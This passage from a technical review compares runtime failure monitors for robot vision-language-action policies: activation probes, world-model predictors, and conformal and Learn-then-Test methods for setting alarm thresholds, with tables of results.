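An alarm counts as early if it comes no later than the onset. The table gives the share of failures with an early alarm, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%. A monitor that guessed at random on the first step would score 20%. All tasks are unseen. GR00T is a VLA from NVIDIA.

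| Test | VLA-TuG | SAFE, LSTM | SAFE, MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-10, π0.5 | 47.9% | 34.9% | 39.9% |
| LIBERO-10, GR00T | 47.4% | 51.2% | 39.2% |
| LIBERO-X, new tasks | 40.2% | 40.4% | 42.3% |
| LIBERO-X, new combinations of familiar elements | 47.0% | 41.2% | 46.2% |
| LIBERO-X, new skills | 39.0% | 30.1% | 23.5% |
| Real robot | 25.8% | 25.1% | 20.2% |

VLA-TuG's advantage is clearest for entirely new skills, where Podolinsky and colleagues report a 30% relative improvement over SAFE's LSTM, or about 9 percentage points. It has no advantage on tasks that differ only mildly from the training tasks. In the tests on a real robot, none of the three predicts failures on an unfamiliar task much better than guessing.

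### New scenes and new wording

A familiar task can also look different or be worded differently when the robot is deployed. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) keep the task the same but put a plush toy or a marker pen on the table, change the background, or reword "pick up the cube and place it in the bowl" as "grab the cube and drop it inside the bowl". They run the VLA under these conditions and add the rollouts to the data used to train SAFE's probe and set its threshold.

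The tests included larger changes, such as new objects, clutter and different lighting. The table gives F1 scores averaged over nine threshold settings. F1 combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are correct.

| Policy | Alarm always on | SAFE | Changed rollouts in training | Changed rollouts in training and threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0, simulation | 0.527 | 0.713 | 0.752 | 0.753 |
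| OpenVLA, simulation | 0.831 | 0.859 | 0.869 | 0.873 |
| π0, real robot | 0.732 | 0.409 | 0.584 | 0.541 |
| π0-FAST, real robot | 0.765 | 0.748 | 0.811 | 0.805 |

The changed rollouts helped in every row, and by this measure nearly all the benefit came from using them in training. But for π0 on the real robot, an always-on alarm still had a higher F1 score than any of the probes. Constant alarms score well on F1 when failures are common, but a monitor should at least beat that baseline.

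Part of the improvement may come from having nearly twice as many examples of failure, rather than from greater variety. In simulation, π0's ordinary training data had 436 successes and only 16 failures, and the changed rollouts added 15 more failures.

Rajaprakash and colleagues also trained a probe entirely in simulation and used real rollouts only to set the threshold. This probe did better than one trained on their small set of real rollouts, which is encouraging because simulated failures don't damage anything real. They note that performance may still fall when the robot meets a kind of change that the training data didn't include.

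Zhu, Liu and Liu (2026), in *VLA-Scope*, instead give the probe the type of change as an input. They ran OpenVLA 1,400 times on ten simulated tasks while changing the background, camera position, wording, lighting, image noise, object layout or starting position of the robot. The policy failed in 27.5% of rollouts with a new layout and 77.5% with a moved camera. One classifier identifies the type of change from the first image and the instruction, with 91% accuracy. A second estimates the risk of failure from the type of change, 14 statistics of the actions so far, and a compressed average of the activations.

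After 60 actions, the AUROC on held-out tasks was 0.850, compared with 0.813 for *ActProbe*, which relies on the policy's actions, and 0.806 for SAFE's MLP. Leaving out the activations reduced it to 0.791, and leaving out the action statistics reduced it to 0.834, so each contains information that the other lacks. But training included all seven types of change, so the result shows transfer to new tasks under familiar kinds of change, which is easier than the test in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*.

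The score also fluctuates. At action 60, only 12.5% of the rollouts that eventually succeeded had a score above the threshold of 0.5, but 50.7% had crossed it at some point by then. A robot that stopped at the first alarm would therefore have interrupted about half of its successful attempts. The full system also misses some failures, because it produces a risk score only when it classifies the scene as unusual. It classified 216 of the 1,400 changed scenes as normal, and 45 of those rollouts failed without a risk score.

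### Naming what went wrong

A failure score alone doesn't show whether the robot should try another grasp or find another place to put the nut. VLA-TuG therefore has a second output that classifies the failure as one of ten types, such as a failed grasp, a failed placement or a lack of progress.

Podolinsky and colleagues report that its balanced accuracy, averaged over the modes, was higher than that of always guessing the most common mode, by up to 149% on seen LIBERO-X tasks and 79% on unseen ones. If all ten modes occur in the test, constant guessing scores 10%, so these figures correspond to about 25% and 18% at best, which is too low to choose a repair automatically. They suggest using the top three candidates and preparing for the riskiest of them, which is more realistic.

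The risk estimate in VLA-Scope is a weighted sum, so an engineer can trace a rise in the score to particular inputs, such as larger changes in the arm's direction or more frequent switching of the gripper. Zhu and colleagues caution that these contributions explain the score, not the physical cause of the failure. The 32 numbers that summarise the activations have no names.

One way to interpret activations is with a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a vector of activations as a combination of a few features from a large set. Researchers name a feature by looking at the situations in which it is active. A monitor could then report that the feature "gripper closed on nothing" is active while the arm is supposed to be carrying a nut. So far the approach has been used more to correct policies than to monitor them. According to Podolinsky and colleagues, SAE-VLA (2026), a steering method of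 this type, needs a person to specify when it should intervene.

Another option is to train a probe to estimate progress. Step 40 of a successful 100-step rollout can be labeled 0.4, so the training needs no failures. If the arm stalled above the peg, the estimate would stop rising. But a slow success would look much the same for a while, and the estimate might still be close to 1 if the arm set the nut down smoothly beside the peg. The activations in VLA-Scope don't provide such an estimate, although Zhu and colleagues call them "execution progress features". The training label there is the final outcome.

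### The price of failure data and access

Collecting failures takes longer as policies improve. A policy that succeeds 90% of the time needs about 300 attempts to produce 30 failures, and one that succeeds 98% of the time needs about 1,500. *SAFE* left out a SimplerEnv task because the policy succeeded in 98% of attempts. Podolinsky and colleagues had to add a second simulated test set to LIBERO-10 to get enough failures. On a real robot, someone also has to reset the scene after each failure.

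Training on too few tasks also appears to make detection worse. In SAFE's original test, which used seven training tasks, its MLP had an AUROC of 0.735 on unseen tasks with OpenVLA. In Ma and colleagues' tests, which used three, it had 0.545. The AUROC also fell from 0.733 to 0.677 for π0 and from 0.804 to 0.695 for π0-FAST. The two tests differ in other ways, but the pattern suggests that varied failures matter more for training a probe than many repetitions of the same failure.

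Each probe is also specific to one version of one policy. In SimplerEnv, the two robots' policies were separately trained versions of the same model, and *SAFE* had to train a separate probe for each because their internal activations were not comparable. A company that updates its VLA every month may therefore need new rollouts every month. Retraining the probe takes seconds or minutes, so nearly all of the time goes into running the robot to collect those rollouts.

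Finally, the operator needs access to the activations. This is straightforward with OpenVLA or π0, whose weights are public, but a supplier that provides only actions would have to compute the score itself or expose the activations. Without activations, a classifier can still use the actions, as *ActProbe* does. Ma and colleagues found *ActProbe* slightly better than SAFE at separating failed rollouts of unseen tasks from successful ones. Podolinsky and colleagues, who counted only alarms raised before the failure began, found it clearly worse than SAFE in most of their tests. This may be because a coming failure shows up in a policy's activations before it affects the actions much.

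## Predicting failure with a learned model of what happens next

A probe can raise an early alarm only if the policy's activations contain signs of the coming failure. Another source of warning is a world model, a neural network that takes recent observations and the robot's actions and predicts what the robot will observe next.

A monitor can wait for the next observation, compare it with the model's prediction, and use the error as the failure score. If the model predicted a nut in the gripper and the camera shows an empty gripper, the error is large. The monitor can instead give the model the action chunk that the policy has just planned, and let a classifier judge the predicted outcome before the robot moves.

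Most of these models predict a compressed version of the image, called a latent, because this is faster than predicting the whole image and most pixels have nothing to do with the task.

### Surprise as a failure score

Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, built a monitor for a two-armed robot that handles cables in a data centre. Its inputs are a short history of images from the gripper cameras, 52 readings of the robot's own state and 41 motor and gripper commands. A pretrained NVIDIA network compresses the images, so the world model itself needs only about 570,000 trainable parameters. It learned from successful runs alone. For each number *z*ᵢ in the next latent, it predicts a value *ẑ*ᵢ and a standard deviation σᵢ, which gives two possible failure scores:

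*s*(uncertainty) = (1/*n*) Σ σᵢ,  *s*(error) = (1/*n*) Σ (*z*ᵢ − *ẑ*ᵢ)²

The uncertainty is available as soon as the model makes its prediction, while the error has to wait for the next observation.

Both scores are noisy, so the monitor averages the last 50 readings, giving the newest ones the most weight. This delays its response. If the weights fall linearly with age and the raw score jumps to a new level, the smoothed score needs 15 readings to get halfway there, or about 1.7 seconds at nine readings a second. A run counts as a failure if its highest smoothed score exceeds a threshold set from successful runs.

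The table gives the results for the cable task, where the usual failure is a dropped cable.

| Score | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| World model, uncertainty | 95% | 12% |
| World model, prediction error | 88% | 12% |
| logpZO | 91% | 13% |
| Autoencoder, reconstruction error | 46% | 19% |

Uncertainty did best, and Ward and colleagues suggest that a prediction can match the outcome by chance even in an unfamiliar situation. But the test used only 16 runs, 7 successes and 9 failures, too few to separate the top three scores. A technician steered the robot remotely in every run, so the test doesn't show how the monitor would do with a learned policy.

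In one failed run, the uncertainty was low while the grippers were empty and rose during three abandoned attempts to grab a cable, which were harmless but rare in the training data. It then climbed steeply when the robot started to pull on a cable that was already plugged in, before the cable dropped. Once the dropped cable was out of view, the uncertainty returned to normal, because empty grippers are common in the training data. An alarm based on this uncertainty therefore has to stay on after it triggers.

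A monitor that measures surprise can also miss failures that the world model predicts correctly. If the policy carries the nut smoothly to a spot beside the peg and lets go, a good world model predicts this because it receives the actions as input, so the error stays small. The model's uncertainty may rise if no successful run released the nut there, but then the monitor is detecting novelty, which also brings false alarms. In a simulated test, changing a block's colour raised the uncertainty, as did removing its friction.

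### Predicting where the objects will go

*Robot-WATCHDOG* (Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret, 2026) reduces the scene to its objects to avoid reacting to irrelevant changes in the image. A VLM finds the relevant objects in the first frame, and a tracking network follows the centre of each one. The monitor represents the scene as a graph whose nodes hold each object's position and velocity and whose edges hold the distance and direction between each pair. A network trained on successful demonstrations predicts where every object will go next, and the failure score is the prediction error summed over the objects. A plate set down on the wrong side of a fork can raise this score even if the arm moved normally.

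They compared it with a simpler score that doesn't use prediction. This score measures how far each object is from the nearest path it took in a demonstration, and adds a penalty when objects don't move together as they usually do. They tested both on four tasks from their earlier dataset and two new ones, setting a table and sorting waste on a conveyor belt. The results table shows the area under the precision–recall curve for individual time steps.

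| Score | Earlier tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with demonstrated paths | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Error in predicted object positions | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Best score from other work | 0.44 | 0.35 |

Tracking objects clearly helped. Predicting their motion did not, and the predictive score was competitive only on the conveyor belt, where objects keep moving by themselves and a fixed set of past paths is less useful. An engineer whose robot works at a static table, with a few dozen demonstrations, has little reason to train a world model to detect failures.

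Both scores use only the centre of each object. A nut's centre hardly moves when the nut lands tilted on the peg, so neither score would be likely to detect that failure. Rolland and colleagues also left out tasks with cloth and liquids, which have no clear objects to track.

### Playing the planned actions forward

*Model-Based Runtime Monitoring with Interactive Imitation Learning* (2023), by Huihan Liu and colleagues, presented an early monitor of the second type. *ContactGuard* (Zheng, Johnson-Roberson and Zhi, 2026) describes this system's policy and world model as trained together on a shared latent. The policy proposes an action, the world model predicts the resulting latent, and the policy proposes its next action from that latent. The monitor repeats this process to simulate several decisions ahead. A failure classifier and a novelty check raise the alarm. The classifier learned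 from the moments when a person took over from the robot, so operators did not have to label failures separately.

The drawback is that the policy and monitor depend on each other. Later monitors treat the policy as a black box and need only the current images and the planned chunk of actions. They can't simulate decisions the policy hasn't made yet, but they can monitor a policy whose internals only the supplier can access.

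### ReAP: predicting in a space built for failure

A general-purpose image network mostly separates scenes by what they contain, so it places a towel task far from a nut task but may place a held nut close to a dropped one. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) therefore shapes its latent space around failure before predicting anything.

In the first stage, a detector learns to compress the current image into 256 numbers, **z**ₜ, and to turn those into a risk between 0 and 1. The target risk is 0 at every step of a successful rollout. In a failed rollout of *T* steps, the target at step *t* is *t*/(*T* − 1), which rises from 0 at the first step to 1 at the last. For example, a failed nut rollout with five steps gets the targets 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. If the nut slips just before the fourth step, these targets are closer to the truth than SAFE's, which label all five steps as failures.

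In the second stage, the detector stays fixed. A predictor estimates the latent *H* steps ahead from **z**ₜ and the first *H* planned actions, and the detector computes the risk of that predicted latent. The monitor raises an alarm if either the current or the predicted risk exceeds its own threshold.

Liu and colleagues tested this on four combinations of policy and simulator. Their main measure is balanced accuracy with a penalty for late detection. A failure detected at the start counts as 1, and one detected 40% of the way through counts as 0.6.

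| Policy and tests | ReAP, with lateness penalty | Best other monitor | ReAP, balanced accuracy | Best other monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 0.701 | 0.622 (SAFE) | 77.0% | 80.8% (FIPER) |
| π0, LIBERO-10 | 0.780 | 0.758 (SAFE) | 86.5% | 87.4% (RND) |
| π0.5, RoboTwin | 0.701 | 0.667 (RND) | 78.5% | 81.5% (FIPER) |
| Fast-WAM, RoboTwin | 0.651 | 0.578 (SAFE) | 77.9% | 63.6% (SAFE) |

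So ReAP's advantage is mostly that it raises alarms early. In three of the four rows, another monitor classified the rollouts more accurately but raised its alarms later.

Judging by the ablations, I think looking ahead contributes less to this than the method's name suggests, at least with OpenVLA.

Its average detection time, counting missed failures as 1, was 0.95 when the detector learned from uniform labels and 0.45 when it learned from rising ones. The predictor alone reached 0.41, and the two together reached 0.33. Changing the labels therefore made a far bigger difference than prediction did. With OpenVLA, the predictor also looks only one step ahead, because that policy plans one action at a time.

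The predictor does use the planned action. When the team replaced that action with one from another rollout of the same task, the predictor's balanced accuracy fell from 76% to 67%. But with a one-step horizon, it probably works more like a classifier that takes the next action as an extra input than like a simulation.

To measure how far ahead of each failure the alarms came, Liu and colleagues had a VLM estimate when the failure began. On average, ReAP's alarms came before that point by 8% of the rollout with OpenVLA and 4.5% with π0, or about 43 and 24 steps of a 535-step rollout. The alarms from SAFE's MLP came about 27 and 10 steps after that point. Each average covers only the failures that monitor caught, so the two monitors are not compared on the same failures, and the onset times are approximate.

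Raising an alarm on either risk also adds false alarms. In one test with OpenVLA, the predictor alone caught 58 of 75 failures and flagged 13 of 75 successes. Adding the detector caught 4 more failures but flagged 8 more successes.

### Checking a grasp before the gripper closes

ContactGuard makes a single prediction, just before the gripper closes. It scans each planned chunk of actions for the command to close the gripper. Half a second before that command, it runs the world model forward 30 steps, to half a second after the gripper would have closed. A linear classifier then checks the predicted latent for signs of failure, and the monitor can stop the robot before it touches the object.

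The world model learned from unlabelled recordings. Only the classifier needed labels, which came from roughly 250 grasp attempts per task. Zheng and colleagues tested the method on a real robot with 50 new attempts at each of four grasps. After an alarm, the robot paused for five seconds, then carried on, so they could see whether the grasp failed. The last three columns compare the AUROC of the full method with that of classifiers that skip the prediction.

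| Grasp | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Predicted outcome | Current images only | Current images and planned actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | 88% | 8% | 0.960 | 0.829 | 0.875 |
| Box | 100% | 25% | 0.966 | 0.843 | 0.963 |
| Pencil | 86% | 11% | 0.930 | 0.833 | 0.833 |
| Towel | 76% | 4% | 0.904 | 0.862 | 0.898 |

This is the best evidence that simulating the planned actions helps, because the current images and planned actions are all the world model receives at that moment, apart from two earlier frames. The benefit is clear for the cup and the pencil but negligible for the box and the towel, where a classifier without a world model would have ranked the attempts about as well.

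The narrow scope makes the problem easier, because a single command marks each grasp and the outcome is visible within a second. If a nut slips halfway to the peg, no such command marks the slip, so ContactGuard would not be running when the nut fell.

### Following a task for thousands of steps

In a long task, the same image can be a sign of progress or of failure, depending on what came before. *Foresight* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives a classifier the whole sequence of predicted latents so far, rather than one latent at a time. The world model that predicts these latents builds on V-JEPA 2, a large network pretrained on internet video. The classifier learns from labels for whole rollouts.

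| Simulated tests | Average steps | Foresight, AUROC | Best other monitor | Foresight, balanced accuracy | Best other monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Long | 253 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 94% | 88% |
| ManiSkill-Long | 1,484 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 80% | 77% |
| BEHAVIOR-1K | 8,557 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 78% | 64% |

The gap in balanced accuracy is widest on the household tasks of BEHAVIOR-1K, which are by far the longest. The monitors are much closer in AUROC. The balanced accuracies are also somewhat inflated, because Zhang and colleagues report each monitor at its best-performing threshold setting.

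On the real robots, a version of the classifier that judged each prediction separately had an AUROC between 0.50 and 0.59, while the version that used the whole sequence reached 0.79 to 0.93.

Foresight uses nothing from inside the policy, so in principle a monitor trained on one policy can be used on another. A monitor trained on rollouts of π0.5 had an AUROC of 0.94 on ACT, a smaller policy, but one trained on ACT had an AUROC of only 0.56 on π0.5. Zhang and colleagues suggest that π0.5 sometimes misses an object, does something else and then comes back for it. ACT's rollouts may contain no such recoveries, which would lead a monitor trained on them to classify the recoveries as failures.

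### Errors that grow with the horizon

A world model that predicts one step at a time uses each prediction as input for the next, so errors accumulate. If each step adds an error of 1 and enlarges the existing error by 5%, the total is about 13 after 10 steps and 66 after 30. ContactGuard counters this in training by penalising errors along the full 30-step prediction. ReAP predicts the final step directly, which avoids the accumulation but makes each prediction harder.

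Looking further ahead did not make ReAP raise alarms earlier. With π0, the predictor's average detection time was 0.46 with a horizon of 1, 5 or 10 steps and 0.48 with 20 or 30. Even a perfect model would also be limited at longer horizons, because the policy replaces its plan after a few steps and may never carry out the later actions in a chunk.

### Bad actions with good predicted outcomes

A world model trained mostly on successes has few training examples of what bad actions lead to. If the policy plans to release the nut too early, the most similar training examples all end with the nut on the peg, so the model may predict that outcome here too. A detector that measures prediction error benefits from this mistake, because the real nut falls and the error is large. But a classifier that checks the predicted outcome in advance can miss the failure, because the prediction looks like a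 success.

Zheng and colleagues tested how ContactGuard's failure predictions respond to planned actions by taking successful grasps, keeping the images and changing only the actions. When they substituted actions from a failed attempt, the predicted chance of failure rose in 64% to 94% of cases, depending on the task. They also replaced the plan with its first action repeated 30 times, which makes the grasp fail because the gripper never closes. The predicted chance of failure then rose by 0.87 in one task but by only 0.02 in another. ContactGuard's training data included failed grasps, so a model trained only on successes could well do worse.

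### The time a prediction takes

The computation uses up part of the warning. ContactGuard needs about 22 milliseconds of its half-second lead, which is little. ReAP's predictor adds about 14 milliseconds to the 67 that π0.5 takes to plan a chunk. Foresight, with its much larger network, takes 184 milliseconds per check according to Liu and colleagues, and an arm moving at half a metre per second travels 9 cm in that time. (The three teams used different graphics processors, so the figures are only roughly comparable.)

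The robot can wait for the prediction before it starts each chunk, which slows every rollout, including the successful ones. Or it can start moving at once and stop if the model predicts failure, which loses some of the advance warning. ReAP eases this tradeoff by running its detector separately, at about 10 milliseconds per image, so it can raise an alarm about the current state without waiting for a prediction.

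## Setting the alarm threshold

A failure score is useful only with a threshold above which the robot stops. Many of the monitors described so far set this threshold using conformal prediction, a statistical method that calculates it from earlier successful rollouts and a tolerable false-alarm rate.

### Small error rates add up

An engineer might pool the scores from every step of the successful rollouts and set the threshold so that 0.1% of steps exceed it. With 300 independent steps, the chance of at least one false alarm in a successful rollout would be 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 26%. Lowering that chance to 5% would require a per-step rate of about 0.017%.

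Camera images taken a fraction of a second apart are nearly identical, so steps are not independent and high scores come in clusters. With a per-step false alarm rate of 0.1%, the share of successful 300-step rollouts that contain a false alarm could be anywhere from 0.1%, if all the steps in a rollout cross the threshold together or not at all, to 30%, if no rollout has more than one high score. The per-step rate alone doesn't determine where a monitor falls in this range.

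The solution is to reduce each successful rollout to its highest score. With a constant threshold, an alarm occurs exactly when the highest score exceeds it, so this number already accounts for the rollout's length and any clustering. Ward and colleagues use the highest score because whole rollouts can be comparable with one another even when the steps within them are correlated. The running total that Agia and colleagues use in STAC never falls, so its final value is also its highest.

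### Ranking the highest scores

Suppose an engineer has recorded the highest score from each of *M* successful rollouts, and the robot is about to complete another successful rollout. The calculation assumes that the *M* + 1 rollouts are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally probable. The new rollout's highest score is then equally likely to take any rank among the *M* + 1 highest scores (ignoring ties).

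Let the threshold be the *k*-th smallest of the *M* old values. The new rollout causes a false alarm only if its rank is above *k*, and *M* + 1 − *k* of the *M* + 1 possible ranks are. So

P(false alarm) = 1 − *k* / (*M* + 1)

For this to be at most α, *k* has to be at least (*M* + 1)(1 − α). The smallest whole number that qualifies gives the lowest permissible threshold, which catches the most failures:

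*k* = ⌈(*M* + 1)(1 − α)⌉

This is called split conformal prediction because it splits the data, using some rollouts to train the score and others to set the threshold. The split is needed because a novelty score is usually lower on its own training data, so a threshold based on that data would be too strict for new rollouts.

With 50 successful rollouts and a target false-alarm rate of 5%, (50 + 1) × 0.95 is 48.45, which rounds up to 49, so the threshold is the 49th value, the second highest. The chance of a false alarm is then 2/51, or 3.9%. A simple 95th percentile falls at the 48th value, which would give 3/51, or 5.9%.

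A 5% bound requires at least 19 rollouts. With 18, the threshold under the formula would be the 19th of 18 values, which doesn't exist. With 10, even setting the threshold at the highest value gives a bound of only 1/11, or 9.1%.

The bound is also an average over all the calibration sets that the engineer might have collected. Once the threshold is fixed, the monitor has one particular false-alarm rate, which may be higher or lower. That rate is above *x* if at most one of the 50 calibration rollouts scored above the level that a share *x* of all successful rollouts exceed. The probability of this is

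(1 − *x*)⁵⁰ + 50*x*(1 − *x*)⁴⁹

The actual rate follows a Beta(2, 49) distribution, whose mean is 2/51. It has about a 28% chance of being above 5% and a 1-in-20 chance of being above about 9%. The table gives the same calculation for other numbers of rollouts. For 10 rollouts, it uses the highest value, even though this misses the 5% target.

| Successful rollouts | Value used as threshold | Average false-alarm rate | Rate with a 1-in-20 chance of being exceeded |
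|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10th | 9.1% | 25.9% |
| 19 | 19th | 5.0% | 14.6% |
| 50 | 49th | 3.9% | 9.1% |
| 500 | 476th | 5.0% | 6.7% |

To be 95% confident that a particular monitor's false alarm rate is at most 5%, an operator needs at least 59 successful rollouts, with the threshold set to the highest score among them.

Tests on real robots often have far fewer successful rollouts. Podolinsky and colleagues had 12 to 14 for each threshold on their robot arm, so they could not bound the false-alarm rate below about 7%. Xu and colleagues aimed for 5% in their robot tests, but in five of eight settings they set the final height of the threshold using fewer than the 19 successes that this target requires. They also found that changing the target between 1% and 10% had little effect on the robot, because with so few rollouts several targets lead to the same threshold.

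### A threshold that follows the task

A constant threshold has to stay above the highest normal score in the task, so it is too loose when normal scores are lower, as with the feeding robot.

Functional conformal prediction handles this by treating a rollout's whole score curve as one object. Xu and colleagues build their time-varying threshold, or band, from two separate groups of successful rollouts. They use the first group to compute the mean score μₜ and a width *w*ₜ at each step. In most of their tests, the width is the largest deviation from the mean at that step among all but the most extreme rollouts, but in some of the robot tests the width is constant.

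For each rollout in the second group, the method finds the largest deviation above the mean, measured in widths:

*D* = maxₜ (*s*ₜ − μₜ) / *w*ₜ

The *k*-th smallest of these values is *h*, and the threshold at step *t* is

δₜ = μₜ + *h* *w*ₜ

A new rollout crosses this threshold exactly when its *D* is greater than *h*. Each rollout contributes one number, so the same ranking argument applies. The second group has to be separate because the mean and width were fitted to the first.

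In this invented example, *h* is 1.5 and the constant threshold is 0.80.

| Moment | Mean score | Width | Threshold from the band | Score in a failed rollout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching for the nut | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.275 | 0.22 |
| Closing the gripper | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Carrying the nut | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.60 |

When the nut slips on the way to the peg, the score of 0.60 is above the band but below the constant threshold, so only the band raises an alarm. However, the band would also raise a false alarm at a harmless score of 0.28 during the reach. For the same target false-alarm rate, the band spreads false alarms over the rollout, while a constant threshold concentrates them where the score peaks.

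How well the band works depends on the score. It made STAC's alarms earlier because STAC's score is a running total, which is always low at the start. The band did worse than a constant threshold with the probe of Podolinsky and colleagues. On familiar tasks with a 15% false-alarm target, the constant threshold caught 64.8% of failures by the time they began and the band caught 40.0%, at nearly the same actual false-alarm rate. This is probably because a trained probe's output means much the same thing at every step, so there is less for a band to correct.

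A band also needs more data, since it divides the successful rollouts into two groups. For the simulated nut task, Xu and colleagues used 269 rollouts for the mean and 629 for the height. For one of the towel tests on the robot, they had 4 and 13. A mean of four curves is only a rough estimate of normal behavior, though a poor mean makes the band less useful rather than invalid. Like the early monitors that compared readings by clock time, a band can also flag a delay as a failure.

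### What the guarantee leaves out

The ranking argument uses only successful rollouts, so it gives no guarantee about how many failures the monitor misses. A monitor that assigned each rollout a random highest score would meet a 5% false-alarm target but catch only about 5% of failures.

An average false-alarm rate of 5% doesn't guarantee that rate for every task. Suppose 90% of successful rollouts are easy tasks with a false-alarm rate of 1%, and the other 10% are hard tasks with a rate of 41%. The average is 5%, but anyone who uses the robot mainly for the hard tasks will see it often stop unnecessarily.

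The most important condition is exchangeability. Ward and colleagues point out that changes in the environment or in operator behavior, hardware wear and sensor drift can all make new rollouts differ from the calibration rollouts. A new version of the policy does the same. The guarantee then no longer applies, and the actual rate may be higher or lower than the target.

Even a modest change in conditions can raise the false-alarm rate. Suppose each successful rollout's highest score follows a normal distribution, and 5% of these scores exceed the threshold. If a new towel raises every score by one standard deviation, the false-alarm rate rises from 5% to 26%, and a shift of two standard deviations raises it to 64%.

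### The crumpled towel and the green towel

This happened in the towel tests of Xu and colleagues, where some monitors flagged nearly every successful rollout. The bands came from the familiar set-up, and most scores did better when the band came from the set-up with the crumpled or green towel.

Yet in simulation, bands calibrated under familiar conditions still worked after the camera moved, although the rollouts weren't exchangeable there either. Xu and colleagues found that their real-world policies were more sensitive to the changes than their simulated ones. Exchangeability is sufficient to guarantee the false-alarm rate, but not necessary. The rate stays on target as long as the highest scores from successful rollouts keep the same distribution, even if the scene looks different.

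Building a new band for each set-up is the direct remedy, but it is slow. The crumpled-towel band used 17 successful rollouts, and the policy succeeded 58% of the time, so collecting them takes about 29 attempts. The diffusion policy with the green towel needed 20 successes at a 52% success rate, or about 38 attempts. Someone also has to notice that the set-up has changed. A VLA that handles new objects every day may never have a stable set-up to calibrate on.

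The comparison between the two kinds of band is rough because Xu and colleagues tested most of the familiar bands on 50 rollouts and the new ones on 20.

### Bounding missed failures as well

Podolinsky and colleagues calibrate on failed rollouts too, so that they can bound both kinds of error. The operator chooses a maximum false-alarm rate α and a minimum early detection rate β, the share of failures caught by the time they begin. A statistical procedure called Learn-then-Test then tests 181 candidate thresholds. It accepts a threshold only if the calibration results would be very improbable if that threshold violated either target.

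With 80 successful and 100 failed rollouts, about as many as in their tests, and both targets at 15%, an acceptable threshold can cause at most three false alarms among the successes and must catch at least 27 of the failures early. Split conformal prediction would allow 11 false alarms. The limit is three because, if the true false-alarm rate were 15%, three or fewer false alarms would occur 0.13% of the time and four or fewer 0.47% of the time. The cut-off is 0.25%, which is a total permitted risk of 10% divided among 40 starting points for the search.

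If a threshold passes, both targets hold with at least 90% confidence for new rollouts that resemble the calibration ones. This confidence applies to the chosen threshold, not to an average over possible calibration sets. If no threshold passes, the procedure abstains, and the operator knows before deployment that the monitor can't meet the requested rates.

The tests used 14 runs on LIBERO-X, each with a different combination of held-out tasks, data and training. On familiar tasks, both targets held in every certified run. The constant threshold from split conformal prediction met its false-alarm target in only 57% to 71% of runs, although its average false-alarm rate was close to the target. Podolinsky and colleagues say this can give a false sense of safety. The result is still consistent with the guarantee, because many individual thresholds can exceed the target rate even when the average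 meets it.

The next table shows how often the false-alarm target held on unseen tasks. All three methods used scores from the same probe.

| False-alarm target | Runs certified by Learn-then-Test | Target held in certified runs | Target held, constant threshold | Target held, band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 of 14 | – | 50% | 36% |
| 15% | 7 of 14 | 86% | 14% | 29% |
| 20% | 7 of 14 | 71% | 21% | 21% |
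| 30% | 7 of 14 | 86% | 0% | 7% |
| 50% | 10 of 14 | 40% | 0% | 0% |

Podolinsky and colleagues summarise this as bounds that stay valid in up to 86% of runs, compared with at most 21% for the baselines. The 86% is six of seven runs, excluding another seven in which the procedure abstained. The 21% is the constant threshold's best result at targets of 15% and above, but the other baseline, the band, reached 29%. At a 10% target, both baselines exceeded 29%, while Learn-then-Test certified nothing. The early detection target held in 57% to 90% of certified runs, depending on the setting.

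Most of Learn-then-Test's advantage seems to come from stricter thresholds. On unseen tasks, Learn-then-Test with a 20% target raised false alarms in 15.5% of successful rollouts and caught 37.0% of failures early. The ordinary constant threshold with a 10% target had similar results, at 15.6% and 35.3%. Results for Learn-then-Test at 30% and the constant threshold at 15% were just as close. These averages cover different sets of runs, but they suggest that an operator who expects unfamiliar tasks could get much of the same protection by using the constant threshold and halving its target.

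Learn-then-Test adds a bound on missed failures, which halving the target would not provide. So far the bound is weak. With a 15% false-alarm target, the highest early detection rate that the procedure could certify in at least half of the runs was also 15%. With a 20% target, it was 35%. The real robot had too few successful rollouts to certify anything useful.

The two targets also give a minimum for the share of alarms that come in failed rollouts. If a share π of all rollouts fail, it is

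πβ / (πβ + (1 − π)α)

When both targets are 15%, this minimum reduces to π, which was about 58% in the calibration data. The guarantee is then only that a rollout with an alarm is at least as likely to fail as any other rollout. Targets of 20% and 35% raise the minimum to 71%.

### Calibrating on changed scenes

Another approach is to make the calibration data more like the data the robot encounters in deployment. In one version of SAFECAST, Rajaprakash and colleagues added their changed scenes and reworded instructions only to the calibration data and left SAFE's probe unchanged, so this version shows how much a better threshold helps on its own.

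| Policy | F1, original calibration | F1, changed scenes added |
|---|---|---|
| π0, simulation | 0.713 | 0.737 |
| OpenVLA, simulation | 0.859 | 0.863 |
| π0, real robot | 0.409 | 0.448 |
| π0-FAST, real robot | 0.748 | 0.753 |

The gains are smaller than those from retraining the probe. Rajaprakash and colleagues' results don't support their suggestion that calibration was the bigger problem for π0-FAST.

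They also report larger gains in a measure they call ROC-AUC, which rose from 0.550 to 0.658 for π0-FAST. They calculate it from the detection and false-alarm rates at nine threshold settings, so it depends on where those thresholds fall as well as on the scores. The usual AUROC depends only on the scores and wouldn't change if the probe stayed the same.

When calibration rollouts mix conditions, the false-alarm rate is an average across them and can differ from the rate in each condition. Suppose half of the calibration rollouts have cluttered tables and half have clear ones, and clutter raises the score. A 5% target for the mixture could then mean false alarms in 10% of successful rollouts with clutter and in none without. The threshold would also miss more failures on clear tables than one set from clear tables alone. If every table in deployment were cluttered, the false-alarm rate would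 be twice the target.

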